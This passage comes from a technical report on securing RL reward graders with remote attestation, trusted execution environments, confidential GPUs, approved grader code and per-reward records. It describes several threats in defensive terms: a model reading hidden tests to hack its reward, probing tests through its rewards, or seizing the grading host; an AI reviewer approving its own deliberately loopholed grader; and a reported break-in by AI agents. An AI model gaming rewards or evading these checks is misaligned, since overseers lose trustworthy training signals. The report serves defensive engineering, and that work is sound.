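None of the seven choices contains a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. One remedy is to finish the handshake first and exchange the report afterwards. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that authenticates this later exchange with a key derived from the connection's secrets. An intruder in the middle has separate connections to the trainer and the grader, with different secrets, so a message made for one should fail on the other.

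Jonathan Hoyland, who had formally analysed exported authenticators, told the March meeting that several of them on one connection need not come from the same device. A trainer that asked for a new report every hour could therefore receive one report from one machine and the next from another. Sardar answered that run-time measurements should solve this problem, but the formal model still treated those measurements as constants.

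The meeting was held by SEAT, the IETF's working group on attestation over secure connections, and the group postponed choosing a protocol. The chairs said that it had to adopt a document on use cases first and would then compare the proposals against it. Their slides listed the initial proposal for attestation during the handshake as out of scope. Yaron Sheffer, who presented a revised version, thought that it now fitted the group's charter, but Sardar disagreed. Sardar is not neutral, because he is the lead author of the competing proposal, although four of its other authors also worked on the handshake version. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows that by 20 September 2026 the group had adopted the use-cases document but no protocol.

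Some vendors moved sooner. On 4 September 2026, Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake, according to Sardar and colleagues, who still counted Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks. (CVE-2026-100835)* (2026) listed only versions of Contrast before 1.16.0 as affected, which suggests Edgeless Systems has since fixed the problem.

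A trainer that must use an affected product can reduce the risk by requiring an ordinary certificate for the grading machine's name as well as a report. NVD recommends certificates on both sides where possible and checks on every available report field, but warns that these measures do not remove the flaw. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that two separate checks can still fail because the certificate and the report may each be valid but belong to different machines. An intruder who had stolen the grading server's certificate key could present that certificate and relay a report from the real server. The paper's system, TLSLatch, keeps the certificate check and ties the report to each connection's state, without changes to the application or its TLS library.

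## Running a grader in a trusted execution environment

A valid attestation report describes what the grading machine loaded, but an administrator could later edit the test program in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent this by shielding the grader's memory from the rest of the machine. The report is then evidence that the loaded code ran unaltered, as well as evidence of what was loaded.

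### How the processor keeps the host out

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The host, which is the server's own operating system and the software that manages the virtual machines, can normally read and change anything inside them. Most current TEEs protect a whole virtual machine from its host.

The first protection is memory encryption. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) describes how each protected virtual machine gets its own temporary key, which circuitry in the processor uses to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips. An administrator who copies the grading machine's memory gets only encrypted data.

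Encryption alone does not stop tampering. Suppose the host saves a copy of the encrypted memory that holds the grader's count of failed tests while the count is 0. After three tests fail, the host could write the copy back, and the grader would decrypt the count as 0. To prevent this, the processor also tracks which virtual machine owns each page, a small block of memory, and blocks the host from writing to protected pages. AMD's original technology, SEV, lacked these ownership checks, and SEV-SNP added them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP because it protects the integrity of memory.

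The host still creates the virtual machine, so it could load a different grader at the start. To make a swap detectable, the processor hashes the initial contents as the host loads them, producing a launch measurement. A virtual machine with the wrong grader would run, but its launch measurement would not match the reference value.

Finally, the report needs a signature from a key that the host cannot read. On Intel TDX, the processor attaches a keyed checksum to the measurements (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026, *PAL*M*). A small protected program made by Intel verifies the checksum and signs the report. The host carries the data from the processor to this program and can block it, but any change to the data would make the checksum fail.

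### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program in an enclave. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine, which contains a full operating system. Both designs include the processor and its security firmware in the trusted computing base and exclude the host, but they differ in how much other software has to work correctly.

| | SGX enclave | Confidential virtual machine |
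|---|---|---|
| Software in the trusted computing base | The grader, its libraries and usually a very small operating system layer | The grader, its libraries and a full operating system with its drivers and services |
| Work needed to move a grader in | Often considerable | Usually little |
| Use with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | No | Yes |

According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, TEEs moved to virtual machines because earlier ones had limited memory and needed special software. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tried both designs in *Confidential LLM Inference* and found TDX considerably easier to use for complex programs. When they ran the language model Llama 2 7B on a single processor without a GPU, SGX added about 5 to 6% performance overhead and TDX about 6 to 11%. On two processors, SGX's overhead rose to as much as 230%, mainly because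 SGX poorly handled memory spread across both.

An enclave could suit a simple checker that compares a model's final number with a reference answer. The calendar task's unit tests need a Python interpreter and ordinary system tools, so a confidential virtual machine is more practical, but a bug in its operating system could break the execution claim. The virtual machine's owner also has to protect the disk, because TDX does not encrypt files automatically.

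### Bringing in the GPU

A large reward model needs a GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory and firmware. A report on the virtual machine does not cover it. NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely available GPU with a confidential mode, and Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it starts:

1. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it.
2. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU. Both sides derive encryption keys from the secret.
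3. The GPU shuts off most of the host's direct access to its memory and control registers.
4. Software in the virtual machine requests the GPU's own attestation report. It follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root key and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
5. If everything matches, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready, and programs can then run on it.

The virtual machine should fetch and decrypt the reward model's weights only after the last step. Otherwise it could send them to a GPU with old or altered firmware.

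The trainer can rely on the virtual machine to check the GPU, if the launch measurement covers the checking software, or it can request attestation reports from both the processor and the GPU. In Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a design for private chat with a cloud model, the user's computer requests both reports before it sends any data.

Even when the GPU is ready, it cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them. Each message carries an authentication tag, and both sides count messages, so the GPU would reject weights that the host had altered or an old message that the host sent again.

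Gu and colleagues found gaps around this channel. The contents of management commands were encrypted, but some information about their order was not, so a host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. They judged that this could partly undermine execution integrity, though they did not use it to change a model's output. When they tried to read every control register from the host, more than 99% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still gave values, and NVIDIA has not published what most registers do. Much of the software that launches work on the GPU is also closed-source, so outsiders cannot fully check whether the protection holds.

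### Models that need several GPUs

A 70-billion-parameter reward model takes up 140 gigabytes. That is too much for one 80-gigabyte H100, but it fits on one of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, each with about 183 gigabytes available. Larger models have to be split across GPUs, and the traffic between the GPUs then needs protection as well.

| Hardware | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
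| Hopper (H100, H200), standard confidential mode | 1 GPU | None |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 GPUs in one server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs in one rack | Encrypted |

According to NVIDIA, attestation in Protected PCIe mode covers both the GPUs and the switches that connect them. Someone who could tap the links inside the server might still read or change the traffic. VentureBeat describes the rack-scale system, the newest of these, as the first to extend confidential computing across the processors, GPUs and their links in a whole rack.

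Running a reward model split across ordinary servers is much slower in confidential mode because the GPUs cannot exchange data directly with the network hardware, so the data must pass through the CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 normally. A newer standard, TDISP, would let a GPU access a virtual machine's private memory directly, without staging data in bounce buffers. Linux gained initial support for parts of this approach in February 2026, but the NVIDIA driver that Gu and colleagues checked still used bounce buffers.

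### What it costs in speed

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost none to more than a third. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a rented cloud machine at fixed request rates. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) switched confidential mode on and off on one server with eight B200s. The table gives the loss in throughput (text processed per second) as a share of normal throughput.

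| Source | GPUs | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | Rising batch and input sizes | 7.5%, falling to 4.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 64 requests at once | 38.9% |
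| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, compressed | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 at once, 2,048 tokens out | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 at once, 256 tokens out | 14.4% |

Wang and colleagues give the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential speed instead of the normal one. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a much larger overhead on an H200, 62.8% at a batch size of 1 and 35.0% at 64, with 128 tokens in and out. The 35.0% figure is close to Asad and Grunseid's result for standard software, so unmodified software may explain part of the overhead.

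Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown to the commands the processor sends to the GPU, which each take about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test with a batch of 8, producing the next token for every request took about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. A larger batch makes the step longer without adding many commands, so the relative slowdown is smaller. Software can also reduce the slowdown by bundling commands and by not making the GPU wait while each token is copied back, but it cannot remove the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

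None of these benchmarks ran a reward model, which reads a long input and returns a single number. Confidential mode slows this workload considerably on several GPUs, because reading the input causes most of the encrypted traffic and there is little output over which to spread the delay. The 14.4% figure comes from the most similar benchmark and could be too low for a reward model. On one GPU, reading is mostly computation, which confidential mode hardly slows. A 70-billion-parameter reward model on a single B200 with modified software might therefore lose only a few per cent of its speed, but a developer should measure this before planning around it. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and NVIDIA, which advertises up to 98% of normal speed, sells the hardware.

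Loading the weights is slower too. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers at about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 normally. At those speeds, the 140-gigabyte reward model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. The delay hardly matters if the model stays loaded for days, but it does matter if one GPU alternates between several reward models. When Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues repeatedly swapped models on one H100, throughput was 45 to 70% higher with confidential mode off (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025).

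A developer may also want to run the trainer in a TEE to get evidence for the use claim. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode made training steps take 11 to 13% longer with 16-bit arithmetic or a tuned mixture-of-experts model, and 24% longer with 8-bit arithmetic on a dense model.

### A laboratory's design, applied to the calendar task

In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a reference design for running models in TEEs. The design is meant to keep users' data, the model's weights, or both secret from everyone else involved, including the cloud provider. It covers the service that runs the model, the preparation of encrypted weights, and the environment in which developers build the protected software. It does not cover training or the links between accelerators, and it does not describe a system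 that Anthropic was already running.

Scoring an answer with a reward model is inference, so the design can also be used for grading. In the calendar task, the hidden tests could run in one confidential virtual machine and the reward model in another that has a GPU. The developer encrypts the tests and the weights, and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key management service holds the decryption keys.

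When the reward model's virtual machine starts, it checks its GPU and creates a new pair of keys. It then sends the key service an attestation report that includes the public key. If the report passes, the service encrypts the decryption key for the weights with that public key and sends it back. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so only it can decrypt the weights. The machine with the tests gets its key in the same way, and would not receive one if somebody had started it with the altered kernel. A TPM can also withhold a key from an altered machine, but with a remote service the developer can withdraw approval without touching the grading machine.

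The trainer now sends the patch and the command log over encrypted connections that end inside the virtual machines. The reward model's machine sends the model's score to the machine with the tests, which applies the threshold and returns a 0 or a 1. The tests and the weights never leave the virtual machines in readable form.

The score still reveals a little about the tests. Someone could submit a patch that is correct for every year except 1900. If it earns a 1, the tests do not include 1900. They could repeat this with other years to work out which ones the tests cover. A model that makes many attempts at the same task can learn about the tests from its rewards in a similar way.

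Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider running the key service with the cloud provider, on the model owner's own machine, or inside the TEE. If the cloud provider runs it, an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account could change the key release policy and decrypt everything. A service inside the TEE avoids this risk but is harder to build.

The design also allows accelerators without a confidential mode, provided that only the TEE on the main processor can use them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Commercial services already use the stronger option, an accelerator with a confidential mode. For example, Google Cloud combines TDX with NVIDIA's confidential mode to support Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

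### Secrecy and integrity

A TEE keeps the tests and weights secret and protects the scoring from changes. People who want a trustworthy reward often need only one of these protections.

| Threat | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the hidden tests and writes a patch that works only for them. | Needed | Does not help |
| A cloud employee copies the reward model's weights. | Needed | Does not help |
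| An administrator changes failing scores to passing ones. | Does not help | Needed |
| An outside provider swaps in a cheaper reward model. | Does not help | Needed |
| A developer tells a regulator that it used a different grader. | May get in the way | Needed |

A developer can keep the tests secret from a confined model without a TEE by storing them outside the sandbox, on a machine the model cannot reach. A TEE becomes useful if the model, or anyone else, might gain control of the grading machine's host.

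Secrecy can be a drawback in the dispute with the regulator. An attestation report could confirm the hash of the hidden tests without revealing them, but the regulator would then know only that the developer used a particular file. Somebody on the regulator's side would have to read the tests to judge whether they were any good.

If the virtual machine signs its scores, anyone who obtains its private key can sign false ones. The grader therefore has to keep that key secret, even if its tests are public.

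### What the host can still do

The host can switch off the virtual machine or cut its network connection at any time. Gu and colleagues, like Nertney and Mandakolathur, treat such denial of service as outside the protection that confidential computing offers. If the trainer ignores attempts whose grading crashed, an administrator could also skew the training by blocking selected results. Encryption hides whether a reply contains a 0 or a 1, but the reply's timing may reveal which if the grader stops at the first failed test. Running every test and replying after a fixed delay would make selective blocking harder. The trainer could also stop the job if too many rewards go missing.

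A TEE does not protect a grader from bugs in its own code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how protected software reads its input could let an attacker take control of it, so they recommend removing unnecessary software. They also point out that an old version with a known flaw remains dangerous as long as the key service will release keys to it.

Graders that run code face a more direct version of this problem because they have to run the model's patch. If the patch runs in the same process as the tests, it may be able to change their results. The processor would not prevent this, since it protects everything inside the virtual machine as a single unit, and the attestation report would look normal. The developer still has to isolate the patch from the test program, for example by running it in a second virtual machine.

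The host also controls the disk and the network. It could supply last month's encrypted tests, which would still decrypt correctly if the key had not changed, so the grader should compare the file's hash with an approved value before using it. If the trainer does not authenticate its patches, the host could also replace one with another, and the grader would compute the correct score for the wrong patch. Systems such as PAL*M therefore measure the inputs as well as the code.

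## Who decides which grader code is approved

A verifier compares a grading machine's hashes with reference values that somebody has to choose. Whoever chooses them decides which tests, prompts and thresholds can produce a reward. If a dishonest employee adds the hash of a grader that gives every patch a 1, a machine running that grader will pass every later check.

### From source code to reference value

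Suppose a programmer adds the year 1900 to the hidden tests for the calendar task. The new grader then goes through five steps before a trainer accepts its rewards.

1. Reviewers read the change and approve one exact version of the source code, identified by its hash.
2. A build server turns that version into a container image, together with the Python interpreter and libraries it needs.
3. The build server hashes the image and signs a statement linking the source hash to the image hash.
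4. The developer signs the image hash as a reference value and publishes it with a version number.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and starts accepting machines that report this hash.

The reviewers read source code, but the grading machine runs the image built from it. An intruder on the build server could add a line to the grader after the review, and the signed statement would then link clean source code to an altered image.

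The download page for *TRACE v0.1*, a format for records about AI workloads, lists each file's hash, exact source version, build script and entry in a public log. It also lists the source repository as private, so someone without access could see which version produced a file but could not read that version's source code.

### Rebuilding the grader

A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. An outsider with the source can then build the grader on another computer and compare the hash with the reference value. If the hashes match, the image came from that source, though the source may still contain bad tests.

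Many builds are not reproducible because the compiler writes the date or a folder name into the output file, or because files are processed in a different order each time. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) avoids this by pinning every dependency by its hash and using reproducible build tools. A verifier can then calculate the reference value from the source instead of asking the developer for it.

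In practice, few projects that use TEEs have builds that others can reproduce. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 such projects and counted 91% as not reproducible. That figure includes 88 projects that could not be tested because they did not supply both source code and a reference to compare with. The researchers reproduced ten of the other 27, three of them only with unpublished information from the developers.

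The causes were often mundane. One framework's hash matched only after its developers supplied the folder path they had used. Another project's instructions named Ubuntu 22.04, but the developers had built the release on Debian 11. Two products created a new certificate during every build, so their hashes changed each time.

Build tools seem to affect whether a project can be reproduced. Among non-academic projects, Wilde and colleagues reproduced three of the seven that used tools such as Nix, which pin dependencies, but only three of the 57 with no identifiable build system. The numbers are small, and teams that choose such tools probably already care more about reproducibility.

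A developer who wants to keep the hidden tests secret cannot publish the source. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) uses an earlier idea, the attestable build, in which the build runs inside a TEE. The TEE's report links the source hash to the image hash, so an outsider can check the link without reading either file. The build software must be open to inspection; otherwise the outsider must trust whoever supplies its reference value.

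### Public logs

An append-only log is a public list. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. The operator hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs until a single one remains, and signs that final hash. Changing an old entry would change the final hash. In a log with a million entries, the operator can prove that a particular entry is present by sending about 20 hashes.

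Suppose the developer approves a lenient grader, uses it for four hours and then withdraws it. If the verifier accepts only reference values in the log, the log must contain that grader's hash. An auditor who finds the hash can demand to see the code. The developer also cannot backdate an approval if the auditor kept a copy of the log's earlier final hash.

This works only if somebody reads the log. Readers also need to compare the final hashes they receive, since a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

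Publishing a hash can reveal the contents of a very short file. If a file contains only a threshold from 0.000 to 1.000, anyone can hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

### Parts of a grader that change often

Approved firmware is comparatively easy to identify because a manufacturer releases the same file to many customers and can publish one reference value for all of them. A grader usually belongs to one developer, who may revise it every week. A developer with 200 graders, each revised weekly, would need about 40 new reference values every working day. At that rate, reviewers may start approving changes without reading them properly.

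The container image is also only part of what determines the score.

| Part | Example of a change that alters scores | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Someone removes the test for 1900. | Hash of every test file |
| Prompt for a model judge | Someone adds an instruction to prefer long explanations. | Hash of the complete prompt |
| Thresholds and score weights | Someone lowers the reward model's pass mark. | Hash of the settings file |
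| Reward-model weights | The developer retrains the model. | Digest (hash) of the weights |
| Shared libraries | A new version compares numbers less strictly. | Hash of each library as it loads |

In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) want operators to hash system prompts, filter rules and safety policies as they load, and to keep them in separate files so that a verifier can see which one changed. They propose this for models that serve users, but it suits a judge's prompt equally well.

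The draft omits a separate start-up hash of the model weights because the files can exceed 100 gigabytes. Instead, the operator encrypts the weights so that decryption exposes any alteration. This detects tampering by someone without the key, but an insider with the key could encrypt a different reward model, which would decrypt normally. The draft also calls for recording a digest and checking the publisher's signature on the model's files. A verifier should compare that digest with an approved value.

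### A reversed ranking under an unchanged hash

Suppose the developer replaces the calendar task's all-or-nothing rule with a weighted sum:

*reward = a × share of hidden tests passed + b × reward model's score*

After it starts, the grader reads *a* and *b* from an unmeasured file in shared storage. The approved values are *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, but an insider swaps them. Patch A is correct for every year but has a terse explanation, while Patch B is wrong for 1900 but has a polished one.

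| | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Reward, approved settings | Reward, swapped settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 1.0 | 0.5 | **0.90** | 0.60 |
| Patch B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 | **0.88** |

If these are the only two attempts in the group, their advantages change from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1. Training then reinforces the wrong patch as strongly as it would have reinforced the right one.

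The container's hash, the launch measurement and the registers all match their reference values, because none of them covers the settings file. A TEE does not help either, since the approved code ran unaltered.

The developer could put the settings inside the container, but would then need a new image for every adjustment. The grader could instead check the file's hash before using the settings, as with tests loaded from disk. Command-line options and environment variables need the same check. Imamura points out that a shared library on the machine can also change without affecting the application's own hash.

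A safer general rule is that the grader may read only the submission and files with approved hashes. If somebody forgets to list a file, the grader stops with an error instead of silently using its unchecked contents.

### Updates, rollback and revocation

During an update, some machines run the new grader while others still run the old one, so the verifier usually has to accept both. This can distort training if the trainer sends attempts from one group to both versions. A patch that fails on 1900 could get a 1 from the old tests while an identical patch gets a 0 from the new ones. The trainer should use a single version for each group, and preferably for a whole stage of training.

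After the update, an insider could still restart a machine with last month's tests. The verifier can prevent this rollback by removing the old hash from its list or by setting a minimum version number. Spina and colleagues require minimum versions for processor firmware, and for GPU firmware and drivers where a deployment uses GPU attestation. If the new grader is faulty, the developer can re-release the old code under a higher version number.

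Revocation withdraws approval before a planned update, for example after somebody finds a bug in the tests. The developer has to notify every verifier and cancel any attestation results that are still valid. The developer also needs to find out which training steps used rewards from the faulty grader, and may have to return to a copy of the model saved before those steps.

A chip maker can also withdraw trust in old processor firmware. Imamura explains that certificates from an attestable build on that firmware then fail, so the developer has to run the build again on a repaired machine. If the build is not reproducible, the new image may have a different hash, in which case the developer must replace the grader on every machine even though its source code has not changed.

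### What to do when a check fails

In the draft by Spina and colleagues, machines are checked every 60 seconds by default, and a machine that sends no evidence for two intervals counts as failed. After a failure, the operator withdraws the machine's keys and, instead of repairing it in place, starts a replacement, which must pass a full check before it receives any keys.

A machine that computes 20 rewards a second can produce 1,200 between checks a minute apart, and some of these may have been computed after the machine was compromised. The trainer could hold each batch of rewards until the next check succeeds, which would delay them by about a minute.

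If the check fails, the trainer should keep the patches and logs and have another machine grade them again. It should not record a 0 for the affected attempts, because that would teach the model that they were wrong. If no approved machine is available, the trainer can leave out the whole group or pause the job. Accepting unchecked rewards until the verifier recovers would let an intruder bypass attestation by making the verifier unreachable.

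### Requiring several approvers

If one person can approve a grader, an intruder needs only that person's key. A verifier can instead require signatures from, say, two of three approvers, and ignore a signature from whoever wrote the change. If each approver has a 5% chance of approving a particular bad change, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of the three approve it is about 0.7%.

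Copies of one AI system are not independent approvers. If the system that wrote the grader also reviews it, a second copy is likely to miss the same bug or accept the same deliberate loophole. If one copy has about a 5% risk of approving a flawed grader, three copies with identical blind spots have the same risk. A human who reads only the AI's summary adds little protection. At least one approver should read the tests directly or use a different AI system to review them. The AI that wrote the grader should not have access to the human approvers' keys.

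Developers can also split approval between teams, with one approving the operating system and another approving graders. Someone on the grading team could then approve a bad test but not a kernel that hides it. Spina and colleagues similarly let the platform vendor set the reference values for the kernel and monitoring software, and the customer cannot override them.

The two-signature rule also needs protection, because an insider could otherwise change "two" to "one" in the verifier's policy and approve the grader without a second signer. The draft recommends including a hash of the verifier's own policy in the evidence, which would let anyone who knows the expected hash detect the change.

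### What a developer or an outsider can learn

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's security team | Source code, tests and all evidence | Whether an intruder or an accident changed a grader | Whether the approvers acted honestly |
| A regulator with hashes and a public log | Hashes and dates | Whether attested machines used logged graders, and how often these changed | What the graders reward |
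| An auditor with the source code | Source code, tests and build instructions | Whether the image came from that source, and what the tests cover | Whether the developer trained with other graders elsewhere |
| A regulator with an audit certificate | Hashes and the results of named checks | Whether the secret code passed those checks | Whether it would fail others |

The last row describes the main proposal in Imamura's paper. Software in a TEE checks the source code, and the TEE's report links the results to the source hash. Together with an attestable build, this lets an outsider connect a running program to those results without seeing its code. The checks can include review by an AI model with a published prompt. They can also measure a secret model's score on a benchmark, so a regulator could ask how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

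The developer chooses which certificates to show, so it could run twenty audits and present only the best. A regulator should therefore specify the checks and the pass mark in advance. The prototype also checks only a Python script's syntax, runs a security scanner on it inside an SGX enclave and produces a signed result, which is far from auditing a grader.

Alternatively, code can be approved before it is used. In *AGAPECert* (2022), a data owner uses attestation to prove to a regulator that it ran pre-approved code from a trusted repository. This could work for a few safety graders that rarely change, but a regulator could not review 40 revisions a day.

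### The MITRE draft and TRACE

The draft by Spina and colleagues, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, comes from a working group convened by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The draft was open for comments until 31 August 2026. It names two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, as founding collaborators, and both sell products that fit the framework. Invary's product, for example, checks a running kernel, and such checks are one of the framework's layers of evidence.

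The framework covers the hardware and firmware, the software that loads, and the behaviour of the running system. For AI workloads, it adds checks on each GPU, the model's weights and signed files, its safety settings, and the outside data sources it may consult. It also calls for a public log of the verifier's results. None of its AI controls is specific to rewards. It leaves the format for evidence about changes in a model's behaviour to a later version.

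TRACE has broader industry support. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the confidential computing company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed it, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which took over its governance in August. The Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work. Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that OPAQUE cited the recent break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason for the standard, arguing that written policies do not prove which controls stayed in force.

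A TRACE record is a signed file with hashes of the model's weights, the running environment, the policy files and the log of tool calls. It also describes how the software was built and links to a public append-only registry. The most useful details for deciding whether to trust an approval are the names of the verifier and the policy it applied. A developer could put the judge's prompt and the score weights in the policy files, and swapping score weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would then change the recorded hash. The format does not require this, and version 0.1 is a developer preview that may still change. Mboizi (2026) notes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a record can show that a workload ran under the stated conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal.

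## Linking each reward to its inputs and to the training update

An attestation report on the grading machine contains no information about individual scores, so it cannot show which patch received a score of 1. To support the binding claim, the grader has to record each score together with its inputs, and the security hardware has to attest to that record. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) calls this kind of evidence a "proof of execution", which shows that a given function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

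### What goes into the record

After scoring a patch, the grader collects six items, each of which prevents a different substitution. It replaces the long ones with their hashes, then hashes the whole list.

| Field | Example from the calendar task | Substitution it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Hash of the prompt | Somebody credits the patch with a 1 from an easier task. |
| Model checkpoint | Hash of the weights that wrote the patch | Somebody passes off an older model's output as the current model's. |
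| Output | Hash of the patch and the command log | Somebody attaches the 1 to a different patch. |
| Grader version | Hashes of the tests, settings and reward-model weights | Somebody uses a score from last month's tests. |
| Score | 0 | Somebody changes the 0 to a 1. |
| Sequence number | Run 7, step 212, prompt 40, attempt 3 | Somebody reuses an old record or leaves one out. |

The list needs a fixed format. If the grader ran the numbers together, prompt 4, attempt 13 and prompt 41, attempt 3 would both become "413", and the two records could share a hash. The grader should also hash the copy of the patch it holds in protected memory. If it hashed a file on a shared disk and read the file again to run the tests, the host could swap the file between the two reads.

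Liao and colleagues tested the effect of leaving fields out of cryptographic proofs that a reward model had computed a score. On two small models, a proof of the computation alone remained valid when they swapped the request, the model, the configuration, the checking program or the order of the proof's steps, and when they replayed an old result. A proof that also covered the surrounding fields failed verification in all six cases.

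The grader has direct access to the patch, its own files and the score, but it usually relies on the model's server for a label identifying the checkpoint, and it cannot check that label itself. If the label is false, the grader will still hash it and the record will look normal. The server therefore has to supply its own evidence of which weights produced the output.

### Reports, hash trees and signing keys

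The grader can put the record's 32-byte hash in the caller data field of an attestation report, along with a 32-byte nonce.

Producing a report for every reward would be slow. A training step with 1,024 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt has 16,384 rewards. If the hardware takes 0.1 seconds per report, producing them in sequence would take about 27 minutes. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured 0.7 to 1.6 seconds to get one report from an Intel TDX machine and one from its H100 GPU. At one second per pair, the reports for the same step would take about four and a half hours.

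A hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs as a public log does, lets one report cover the whole step. Only the tree's final hash, the root, goes into the report. With eight records, proving that the third is included requires the hash of the fourth, the combined hash of the first two and the combined hash of the last four. With 16,384 records, the proof requires 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

The grader can also sign each record with a private key, if its attestation report includes the matching public key. Anyone who has checked that report can then check any number of signatures without involving the security hardware again.

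| Method | Time for 16,384 rewards | Proof for one reward | When the proof is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report per reward | About 27 minutes | A full report | After each report |
| One report over a hash tree | About 0.1 seconds, plus hashing | 14 hashes and a shared report | After the last reward in the step |
| Signature from a certified key | About 1.6 seconds, at 0.1 milliseconds each | One signature and a shared report | Immediately |

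Signatures suit a trainer that uses rewards as they arrive, but a thief can use a stolen key until the trainer stops accepting it. With a hash tree, an intruder needs a new report for each step, and the verifier can put a new nonce in each one. A grader could do both with little extra computation, by signing each reward immediately and putting the tree's root in a report at the end of the step. The report would also prevent anyone from adding or changing records for that step later.

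### PAL*M: attesting an operation with its data

PAL*M, from January 2026, is the most complete published system for tying a model's inputs and outputs to an attestation report. Its software runs in a TDX virtual machine with an H100 in confidential mode. For each operation, the report includes the operation's name, a challenge, and hashes of the inputs and outputs, plus the GPU's own evidence when the operation uses the GPU. PAL*M supports ten operations, including training, fine-tuning, evaluation and single answers, but none is a reward calculation or a reinforcement-learning update. A reward model's score could fit the format for a single answer, which covers the query, the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process) and the response.

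Hashing the model accounted for most of the extra time needed to attest one answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, attestation increased the job's running time from 15 seconds to 43, of which hashing took 27. In a session of 50 prompts, the system hashed the model only once, and attestation increased the total time from 227 seconds to 256. For the 16,384 rewards in the example, hashing a model of this size once per reward instead of once at start-up would add about five days.

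Large training datasets often stay on a disk that the host controls, and the trainer reads records in random order. Hashing the records in sequence would give a different result for each order, so there would be no single reference value. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers, and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. If three records become 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 in any order. If the host replaces the second record with another copy of the first, the product is 63. The system also includes each record's position in the hash input, so the host cannot supply one record when the trainer requests another.

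The method works only if the operation reads every record exactly once. For partial access, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a hash tree instead.

| Operation | Extra time, data in protected memory | Extra time, data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Evaluation on multiple-choice questions | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
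| Preparing a dataset | 0.4% | 37.6% |

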